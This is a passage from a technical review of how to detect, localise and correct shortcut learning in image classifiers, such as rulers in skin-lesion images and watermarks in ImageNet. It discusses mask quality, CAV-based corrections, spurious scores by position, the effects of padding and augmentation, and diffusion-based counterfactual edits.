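Pahde and colleagues measured the quality of the masks on two artefacts they had inserted, because they knew the true outline only for those. One measure is the share of the heatmap's relevance that falls inside the true outline. The other is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the computed and true masks share, divided by the total area they cover.

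| Network and layer | Timestamp: relevance inside | Timestamp: IoU | Microscope border: relevance inside | Microscope border: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
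| ResNet50, block 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The timestamp masks are usable. The microscope masks overlap poorly with the true masks because the networks responded only to the edge of the circle, while the true mask covers the whole artefact. A thin ring that lies entirely within the true mask but fills a tenth of it has an IoU of 0.1. A low score can therefore mean that the network responded to only part of what a person outlined as the artefact.

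The layer that gives the best ranking may give poor masks. In the VGG16, layer 4 gave the best ranking of the timestamps (0.85) but the least accurate masks (IoU 0.26).

Pahde and colleagues show example masks but no scores for rulers, band-aids, pacemakers and insertion tubes, so readers can only judge by eye, from a few pictures, how accurately the method outlines artefacts whose position varies. They found no reliable way to propagate relevance back through the vision transformer, so they scored superpixels with SHAP instead. The resulting masks can be no finer than the superpixels, which may not follow the outline of a ruler.

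### What correction methods need to know

The difference between knowing which images contain an artefact and knowing where it lies becomes important when someone wants to correct the network. One family of methods continues the training with a penalty for paying attention to a forbidden region. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) adds

$$L_{RRR}=\sum_{p}\left(m_p\,\frac{\partial \log f(x)}{\partial x_p}\right)^2$$

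where the mask $m_p$ is 1 for pixels of the artefact and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is large if small changes to the artefact's pixels would change the output. For a copyright tag that is always in the same corner, one mask serves the whole collection. A ruler needs a new mask for each image, which means 3,445 masks in ISIC 2019.

The other family works along the CAV. RR-ClArC, a variant of the framework that Anders and colleagues introduced, penalises the network if its output changes when the activations move in the artefact's direction:

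$$L_{CAV}=\left(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot h\right)^2$$

This needs only a yes-or-no label for each image used to fit $h$, not a mask. It can also correct a diffuse shortcut such as brightness, which a mask could not outline.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two on networks that had learned the inserted artefacts. The table shows the accuracy when every test image contained the artefact:

| Correction | VGG16, microscope | VGG16, timestamp | ResNet50, microscope | ResNet50, timestamp |
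|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 67% | 28% | 62% |
| RRR, true masks | 73% | 96% | 51% | 82% |
| RRR, masks computed from the CAV | 73% | 95% | 43% | 76% |
| RR-ClArC, no masks | 64% | 95% | 76% | 96% |

For the VGG16, computed masks worked about as well as true ones, even for the microscope border, where the two hardly overlapped. The computed mask covers the edge that the network reacts to, which is probably enough for the penalty to work. For the ResNet50, accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower with computed masks than with true ones, and RR-ClArC, which corrects the network along the CAV, was clearly better than either kind of mask. For the vision transformer, masks worked better than RR-ClArC. True masks raised accuracy from 27% to 59% with the microscope border and from 42% to 54% with the timestamp, while RR-ClArC raised it only to 31% with the border and left it unchanged with the timestamp.

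A quicker method, P-ClArC, removes the CAV's direction from the activations without further training. It can also remove useful information. For the VGG16 with the microscope border, it lowered accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%. Applying it only to images that meet a condition, such as containing the artefact according to the CAV, kept accuracy at 84%.

These artefacts were inserted, and the microscope border doesn't move, but *Navigating Neural Space* also reports a correction for real band-aids. In a VGG16, the band-aids received 51% of the relevance before correction, 46% after correction with an SVM-based CAV and 31% with a pattern-based one. The choice of CAV mattered even more for the inserted timestamp, where accuracy on stamped images rose from 28% to 36% with the SVM-based CAV and to 69% with the pattern-based one. An auditor may therefore want to use the SVM-based CAV to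 find the images and the pattern-based one to correct the network.

Wrong labels can spoil the correction. In Delzer and Bender's test on ovarian follicles, RR-ClArC raised the average accuracy over the four subgroups from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. P-ClArC reached 78.3% with the same SpRAy labels, so label errors can't fully explain the drop. Still, it makes sense to check the labels by hand before using them, as the ranking loop requires.

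### A direction is not yet a reliance

A CAV that finds every ruler shows only that the network encodes rulers. To find out whether the network relies on them, an auditor has to change the rulers in the images and record the output.

Pahde and colleagues suggest a version of the bias score that replaces activations with relevance computed for one category at a time. An image then scores highly only if the artefact's channels contributed to that category. Their retrieval tests, however, used activations.

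Another check is the sensitivity $\nabla_a f(a)\cdot h$, which RR-ClArC penalises and TCAV uses to compute its scores. It can mislead if the CAV $h$ points in the wrong direction. In the example with channels A and B, suppose the network's output depends only on channel B, so its gradient is (0, 1). Rulers then don't affect the output, and using the pattern (1, 0) as the CAV correctly gives a sensitivity of 0. Using the classifier's weights (1, −1) gives −1, which wrongly suggests that rulers count against the category.

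*Navigating Neural Space* shows the opposite error with computer-generated birds. Each of ten categories had one defining part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and all the other parts were random, so the network had to use the defining part. TCAV detected this dependence perfectly in all three networks tested when it used pattern-based CAVs, but understated it in two of them when it used classifier weights.

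## What do adding, moving and removing the artefact show?

To find out whether a network relies on rulers, an auditor can take an image without a ruler, paste one in and run the network on both versions. The lesion, the skin and the camera are the same in both, so any change in the output must come from the ruler or the pasting. A heatmap can't establish what caused a change in the output, and neither can comparing different images with and without rulers, because those images also differ in other ways. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pacemakers, which tend to appear in the same X-rays as text markers. If a network does better on those X-rays, either one could be the shortcut.

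### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues used an intervention of this kind to establish which of their networks relied on an added signal before they tested the heatmaps. They take images that lack the artefact *c* and that the network does not assign to category *j*, add the artefact to each, and count how often the answer changes to *j*. The result is the spurious score:

$$S_{c,j} = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

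Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, and $x \oplus c$ is the same image with the artefact added. If a network classifies 200 images as benign and adding a ruler changes its answer to melanoma for 120 of them, the score is 0.6. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every category and every signal.

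Many networks trained on real data probably lie between these thresholds. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) reports a typical case, in which adding a black frame switched the network's prediction to malignant for 197 of 884 skin lesions (22%). The 884 included both benign and malignant lesions, and those the network already classified as malignant could not switch, so the spurious score would be higher than 22%.

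*Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses a similar measure that counts every changed answer, whatever the new category. Adding a marker to 9,000 small photographs of things other than cars changed 33.5% of the answers of a network that had learned to associate the marker with cars, and 1.2% of a comparable normal network's answers. Training the first network further on correctly labelled pictures with the marker lowered the 33.5% to about 10%.

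The score depends on the category it is calculated for. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) describes a test in which researchers copied real rulers from one skin image to another. Adding a ruler switched 81 answers on average, 76 from malignant to benign and 5 from benign to malignant. An auditor who assumed that rulers suggest cancer and calculated the score only for "malignant" would have found almost no effect.

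The effect also depends on the ruler. The number of switched answers had a standard deviation of 87 between rulers, which was more than the average. For a network trained partly on generated images, a thin ruler at the bottom of the picture had the opposite effect to most others. This could be due to its shape or its position, and a test with one ruler in one place can't separate the two.

### One score for each place

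The spurious score extends easily to a moving artefact. The auditor pastes the same ruler into the same images at each position *p* and calculates a separate score for each:

$$S_{c,j}(p) = P\big(f(x \oplus_p c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

In this invented example, three networks each classify 200 images without rulers as benign. The table shows how many of these images each network classifies as melanoma when a ruler is placed in each corner in turn, with the score in brackets.

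| Position of the ruler | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 124 (0.62) | 4 (0.02) | 4 (0.02) |
| Top right | 120 (0.60) | 6 (0.03) | 6 (0.03) |
| Bottom left | 116 (0.58) | 188 (0.94) | 8 (0.04) |
| Bottom right | 120 (0.60) | 10 (0.05) | 6 (0.03) |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Network A relies on the ruler wherever it is. The small differences between corners could be chance, since the standard error of each score is about 0.035. Network C is unaffected by the ruler. Network B relies on it only at the bottom left, so a test at the top right would miss this, and the average understates how large the ruler's effect can be.

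The harm this does depends on where real rulers lie. If 70% of them are at the bottom left and 10% in each of the other corners, the weighted score is 0.67 for network B and 0.59 for network A. Network B is then worse, although its unweighted average is less than half of network A's.

Such differences occur in practice. For example, Rosenzweig and colleagues' ResNet50 reacted mainly to patches in the lower part of the street scenes.

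### Why the place should not matter, and why it does

Convolutional filters are translation equivariant, meaning that when a ruler moves in the image, the filter's response moves with it. Spatial pooling then discards the position, which makes the pooled output translation invariant. In theory, a network built this way should have the same spurious score wherever the ruler is.

The image border breaks the rule. A filter at the edge extends past the image, and most networks fill in the missing pixels with zeros, which is called zero padding. Suppose a row has five pixels and a filter copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour. A bright pixel at the right end, 0 0 0 0 1, gives 0 0 0 1 0, with a maximum of 1. A bright pixel at the left end, 1 0 0 0 0, gives 0 0 0 0 0, with a maximum of 0, because its copy would lie outside the row. The network's output can therefore differ between left and right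 even after pooling.

One such filter affects only pixels at the very edge, but networks stack many layers, and each can spread the effect further inward. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, measured how far it reaches. They put a small photograph at the top left or bottom right of a black square, surrounded the square with a black border of varying width, and trained networks to tell the two positions apart. A ResNet-18 still succeeded with a border of 128 pixels, while no point in a standard 224 by 224 image is more than 112 pixels from the edge. Even a BagNet, which looks only at small patches, could recognise the position near the border.

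In a second experiment, they tested whether a network uses position when it doesn't need to. The task was to say whether a red block lay to the left or right of a green one. In training, one category was always near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. The test images either kept these positions or swapped them:

| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same positions | Accuracy, swapped positions |
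|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, usual width | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Pixels from the opposite edge | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zero padding, wider | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual padding, the network relied almost entirely on position, although the colours alone would have solved the task. The wider padding lets every part of the filter pass over every pixel, so the filter treats every position the same. It also made networks trained on photographs a little more consistent. A standard ResNet-18 gave the same answer to two shifted copies of a photograph in 86.4% of cases, compared with 88.4% for one with wider padding. An auditor who moves a ruler can therefore expect some answers to change even if the network doesn't rely on the ruler.

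Researchers disagree about whether networks without padding can encode position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that they can't, but in Kayhan and van Gemert's test, networks without padding relied on position most. This may be because the methods differed. In earlier work, *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), researchers trained a small extra network to read position from another network's features, whereas Kayhan and van Gemert gave their network a strong incentive to use position. Without padding, filters also pass over the outermost pixels less often than over the rest, which may be enough to reveal position. Both groups agree that ordinary zero padding reveals it.

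*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) adds that information about position can survive pooling because different channels encode different positions. So if a network uses one channel for rulers at the left and another for rulers at the right, methods that compare pooled channels can still put the two kinds of image in separate clusters.

### Position in transformers

Vision transformers handle position differently. They turn each patch of the image into a list of numbers and usually add a second list that encodes where the patch was:

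$$Y_i = \mathrm{Linear}(X_i) + P_i$$

Here $X_i$ is patch *i* and $P_i$ is its position embedding, which the network learns during training. The embedding lets the network treat the same tick marks differently at the bottom left and the top right. Without it, the transformer would treat the patches as an unordered collection.

Transformers use this information. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the positional features between patches, which lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. Some newer transformers encode position while comparing patches instead of adding a list to each patch. They also depend on position, and *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that every type of encoding ties the network's features partly to fixed places.

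A transformer's reliance on position depends partly on its data. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) estimated what share of the output comes from the position embeddings rather than the image. The share was low for satellite pictures, where a river can appear anywhere in the image, and high for house numbers, where the task is to read only the middle digit. On the satellite pictures, the transformer did better without position embeddings.

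As a check, they made a dataset in which pictures from some categories always lay in the same corner and those from the other categories lay in a random corner. The share was significantly higher for the categories with a fixed corner. The measure shows that the network uses position, but not whether it uses a ruler's position, so it can't replace the score for each place.

### Training images that show the artefact in one place

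A network may not learn to recognise an object at every position, even when its design allows it to. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn*, trained convolutional networks on 50 by 50 pixel objects that always lay at the left edge of a 224 by 224 pixel image. They then tested them on the same objects at 19 by 19 positions and mapped the accuracy. An auditor could map the spurious score in much the same way.

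Most networks that started from random weights recognised the objects only near where they had seen them during training. A ResNet-50 failed too, even though it averages each channel over all positions. Its accuracy map had a checkerboard pattern, which the researchers link to layers that skip every other position. Of the networks tested, only a DenseNet-121 did well on most of the datasets without earlier training.

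Networks first trained to classify ImageNet photographs did much better at new positions. Biscione and Bowers suspected that random crops during that training were the reason, and found that simple images with objects in all positions often had the same effect. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) similarly concludes that such changes to the training images matter more than the network's design. But later training can undo the effect. One network recognised objects anywhere with at least 95% accuracy, but after further training with the same objects in one place, its accuracy over all positions fell to 79.6%.

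Many medical classifiers start from ImageNet weights and then learn from medical images. If the marker in those images is always in one corner, the trained network may react to it anywhere in the image, only in that corner, or strongly in the corner and weakly elsewhere. The network's design doesn't determine which of these happens, so the auditor has to measure it.

### How crops and flips move a fixed mark

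Developers often alter training images at random to make a network more robust. One such alteration is a horizontal flip, which mirrors the image, usually half the time. A tag at the lower left then appears at the lower right, with any text in it mirrored.

A random crop keeps one window of the image and discards the rest. Suppose the image is 256 pixels wide, the window is 224, and the tag covers columns 10 to 29, counting from 0. The window can start at any column from 0 to 32. The tag is complete in 11 of these 33 positions, partly cut off in 19 and missing in 3. When it is complete, it lies between 0 and 10 pixels from the window's left edge, so this crop moves it only slightly. Many training programs also cut smaller windows and enlarge them, which moves the tag further.

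These changes teach the network to recognise the tag in more places, but they don't remove the shortcut, since the tag still predicts the label in every image that contains it. The original images still show the tag in one corner, so the average heatmap may look like that of a fixed shortcut even though the network would react to the tag almost anywhere.

Bruintjes and van Gemert found that such changes made transformers depend less on position. Accuracy rose on data where position was irrelevant and fell on data where it was useful.

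### Which type of network is more susceptible?

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared three types of network on digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs. They added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to each training image, in a different place for each category. All the networks were nearly perfect on test images with the patch. On test images without it, transformers lost the most accuracy, followed by simple fully connected networks and then convolutional networks. Higher learning rates increased reliance on the patch.

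The patch looked the same in every category, so only its position indicated the category. A transformer receives the position directly, while a convolutional network has to infer it from the borders, which could explain the ranking. This result is little evidence of how networks would treat a ruler that indicates the category wherever it lies. Suhail and Sethi only removed the patch. Moving it to another category's position would have shown whether the networks then predicted that category.

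### A watermark on every ImageNet picture

The best-known test with a real shortcut suggests the opposite. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied the ImageNet category "carton". Many of its training pictures have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none of its validation pictures do. When the researchers put a transparent watermark at the centre of every picture in the ImageNet validation set, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the wide range of networks they tested, the average drop was 10.7 percentage points.

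| Network | Change in accuracy, all categories | Change in average probability of "carton" | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| RegNet (RG-32gf) | −14.1 | +3.74 | +32 |
| Transformer, ViT-B/32 | −8.7 | +1.20 | +34 |
| Transformer, ViT-L/16 | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |

All figures are in percentage points. The last column is the clearest evidence of a shortcut, because a watermark should not make a carton easier to recognise. The networks also reacted to watermarks whose text differed from that in the training pictures, so the presence of writing seems to matter more than the wording.

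The drop in accuracy overstates how much a model relies on the writing. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but the probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Many of the new errors therefore probably went to other categories, perhaps because the writing covered the object. For CLIP, the probability of "carton" hardly rose across all pictures, yet accuracy still fell by 4.4 points. The spurious score avoids this problem by counting only the answers that change to "carton".

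The transformers lost less accuracy than the ResNet-50, the reverse of Suhail and Sethi's ranking. In this experiment, the artefact alone identifies the category, and its position adds no information. The networks also differ in size and training data, so neither experiment shows that one type is safer in general.

The test watermark was always in the centre, as in the training pictures. The score by position would measure how strongly the networks react to it in a corner. *MiMu* (2025) describes experiments that vary the font, size and position of added watermarks, because an earlier benchmark had kept the position and size of its shortcuts fixed.

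### Removing an artefact with a diffusion model

Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray is harder than pasting in a ruler, because the area behind the pacemaker has to be filled in plausibly. Weng and colleagues developed FastDiME to do this. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. FastDiME adds noise to the X-ray and then uses the model to remove it. At each removal step, a second network that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker".

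The second network works poorly on noisy images. An older method, DiME, therefore generated a complete clean image at every step, which was slow. FastDiME estimates the clean image directly from the noisy image $x_t$ and the model's own prediction $\bar\epsilon$ of the noise in it:

$$\bar x_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ describes how much of the original signal remains at step *t*. Editing 1,000 face photographs took 46 minutes, compared with more than 12 hours for DiME.

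FastDiME also finds its own mask. It compares the estimated clean image with the original $x_0$ and marks the pixels that differ by more than a threshold, which gives a mask $M_t$ of ones and zeros. Outside the mask, it puts back the original image with the matching amount of noise, $x_t^{orig}$:

$$x_t' = M_t\, x_t + (1-M_t)\, x_t^{orig}$$

The program does this only in the second half of the process, because the early estimates are blurred. It calculates a new mask for each image, so the pacemaker or ruler can be in a different place each time.

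To test whether the edits reveal reliance, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images contained the artefact, with the reverse proportions in the negative images. At 50%, the artefact predicts nothing. They then flipped the artefact in a balanced set of test images, removing it where it was present and adding it where it was absent, and measured the average change in the classifier's output, on a scale from 0 to 1:

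| Task and artefact | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The output changed more when the artefact was more closely linked to the label. But it also changed by up to 0.14 when there was no link, so the figure for a single network means little without a balanced network to compare it with. For rulers, the change was hardly larger at 75% than at 50%.

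Adding and removing the artefact can also give different results. For the network trained on fully biased data, adding a drain raised the output for "collapsed lung" by 0.22 on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Removal may have left traces of the drain, or the network may have used other signs in those X-rays. An auditor who only removed drains would have seen little evidence of the shortcut.

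FastDiME depends on the network that recognises the artefact. If most patients with a pacemaker are ill, this network may learn signs of illness, which the edit would then remove too. To reduce this risk in the medical tests, Weng and colleagues trained the network only on images of patients with the disease. The edits also fail if the network classifies a barely changed image as free of the artefact, because the steering then stops. FastDiME also determines where an added ruler goes, so pasting is better for calculating a score for each position.

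### Painting over small cues that nobody has named

Müller and colleagues, the team that misled a convolutional network with dots, also proposed a way to remove such cues without knowing what they are. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, they place a "lens" in front of the classifier. The lens consists of two networks. One produces a map *A* with values from 0 to 1 that marks where to change image *I*, and the other produces a replacement picture *R*:

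$$I' = A \cdot R + (1-A)\cdot I$$

The classifier trains to recognise the category in the altered image *I'*, while the lens trains to make it fail. To prevent the lens from painting over everything, the researchers add a penalty when the average of *A* exceeds a limit ρ:

$$L_{repr} = \max\Big(\rho,\; \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\Big) - \rho$$

With ρ = 2.5%, the lens can change about 26 pixels of a 32 by 32 image without penalty, roughly a 5 by 5 square. It has the most effect when it removes something small that the classifier relies on heavily. The training data also includes the original images, because without them the classifier would stop using the shortcut and the lens would stop removing it.

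The researchers trained classifiers on images with an added shortcut and tested them on clean ones:

| Images and added shortcut | Accuracy without the lens | Accuracy with the lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose colour gives away the category | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose location gives away the category | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans, none | 78.9% | 76.1% |
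| Geese and pelicans, logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, text across the whole picture | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens restored nearly normal accuracy for dots and logos, but it helped much less with text because the text was too spread out. The auditor can also see what was removed in the pictures the lens produces. The lens changed the colour of coloured dots, and it filled in dots with background when their location was the clue.

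The map *A* is new for every image, so in principle the lens can follow a ruler that changes position between images. Müller and colleagues tested dots in several places, but each place belonged to one category, and they didn't test a mark that moved at random within a category. On real COVID-19 X-rays, the lens removed text and markers from the corners. They had no clean test images for this experiment, so they judged the result with Grad-CAM heatmaps, which is weaker evidence. The method also assumes that small cues are shortcuts and real signs are larger, so the lens might paint over a real sign as small as a tiny lung nodule.

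### Does the edit itself change the answer?

One objection to all these tests is that an edited image may be unlike any the network was trained on. Blacking out a region is the simplest edit, but also one of the most disruptive. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that blacking out regions shifts the network's predictions towards unrelated categories and keeps it from using the rest of the image properly. As a result, explanations from LIME, which hides parts of the image to produce them, were no better than random ones.

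With a transformer, an auditor can avoid this problem by leaving out the patches that contain the artefact instead of painting over them. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), transformers still recognised pictures when patches were left out, while a ResNet-50 gave wrong but plausible answers for the same pictures when those areas were masked.

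For convolutional networks, the best reply is a control, such as DeGrave and colleagues' random patches or Rosenzweig and colleagues' shuffled pixels. To test a ruler, the auditor could paste a plain strip of the same size at the same positions and subtract the strip's score from the ruler's. If the ruler scores 0.60 and the strip 0.15, only the difference of 0.45 is evidence that the network relies on the ruler's appearance.

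A generated edit looks more natural but can change more than the auditor intended. Delzer and Bender explain that a good edit should visibly change a single feature and still look like a real image, and that these aims can conflict. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits X-rays according to written instructions. The edited X-rays often showed an enlarged heart, whatever the instruction said. A network trained with these images then learned a slight shortcut in the opposite direction, because each image showed only one disease.

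In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing image generator to a new hospital's X-rays, which requires less data than training one from scratch. They tested it on a diffuse shortcut, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, on data with increasingly strong links between direction and diagnosis. Changing the direction altered 11% of the diagnoses when there was no link and 47% when the link was strongest. AUROC on real images, the usual test score, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so it would not have revealed the problem.

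The generator can also add or remove medical devices, which occupy only part of the image. A separate network classified 72.9% of these edits as successful. Failed edits make a network's reliance on the device look weaker than it is. If 27% of the edits leave the image unchanged, even a network that relies entirely on the device would change its answer in only 73% of the test images.

In the most careful check of such an audit, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026), Rahman, Islam and colleagues trained a diffusion model that can strengthen or weaken seven features that dermatologists look for. However, increasing pigmentation also increased the sign for a blue-whitish veil, more than twice as much as it increased pigmentation itself.

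They then tested the audit on 16 control networks, each of which had learned to detect one known feature from images matched on the other six. The audit identified the right feature every time, while TCAV did so for 11 of the 16. But networks trained on shuffled labels also produced statistically significant reactions, so significance alone is weak evidence. Real melanoma classifiers reacted to pigmentation about four times as strongly as the networks trained on shuffled labels.

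The features in these tests were medical, but the same controls would suit artefacts such as rulers. An auditor could train one network to detect rulers and several on shuffled labels. If the audit fails to flag the first network, or gives results as strong for the others, it is not reliable enough to judge the network in question.

### Hiding the evidence instead of the artefact

Masking an artefact can also hide tissue that the network should be using. Ink often lies on the lesion, and a chest drain lies over the collapsed lung, so if the network's prediction changes after an auditor covers either one, the missing tissue may be the reason. When Achara and colleagues masked suspected shortcut regions, the gap between subgroups grew more often than it shrank. Adding the artefact to clean images avoids part of the problem if the auditor keeps it off the lesion.

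The reverse test hides the relevant region. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and found that networks could still diagnose diseases better than chance. Networks trained on complete X-rays even did better when shown only the surroundings than when shown only the relevant region.

Most interventions require the auditor to guess what the artefact is before pasting or removing it. Clustering, patches and channels can supply candidates, and the lens searches for its own. Hiding the relevant region requires only an outline of the organ or lesion, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what the artefact is or where it lies. If the network still gives correct answers, what remains visible must be informative. It could be a marker, the patient's posture, a real sign of disease elsewhere in the body, or the shape of the mask,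 which can reveal the size of the heart or lungs.
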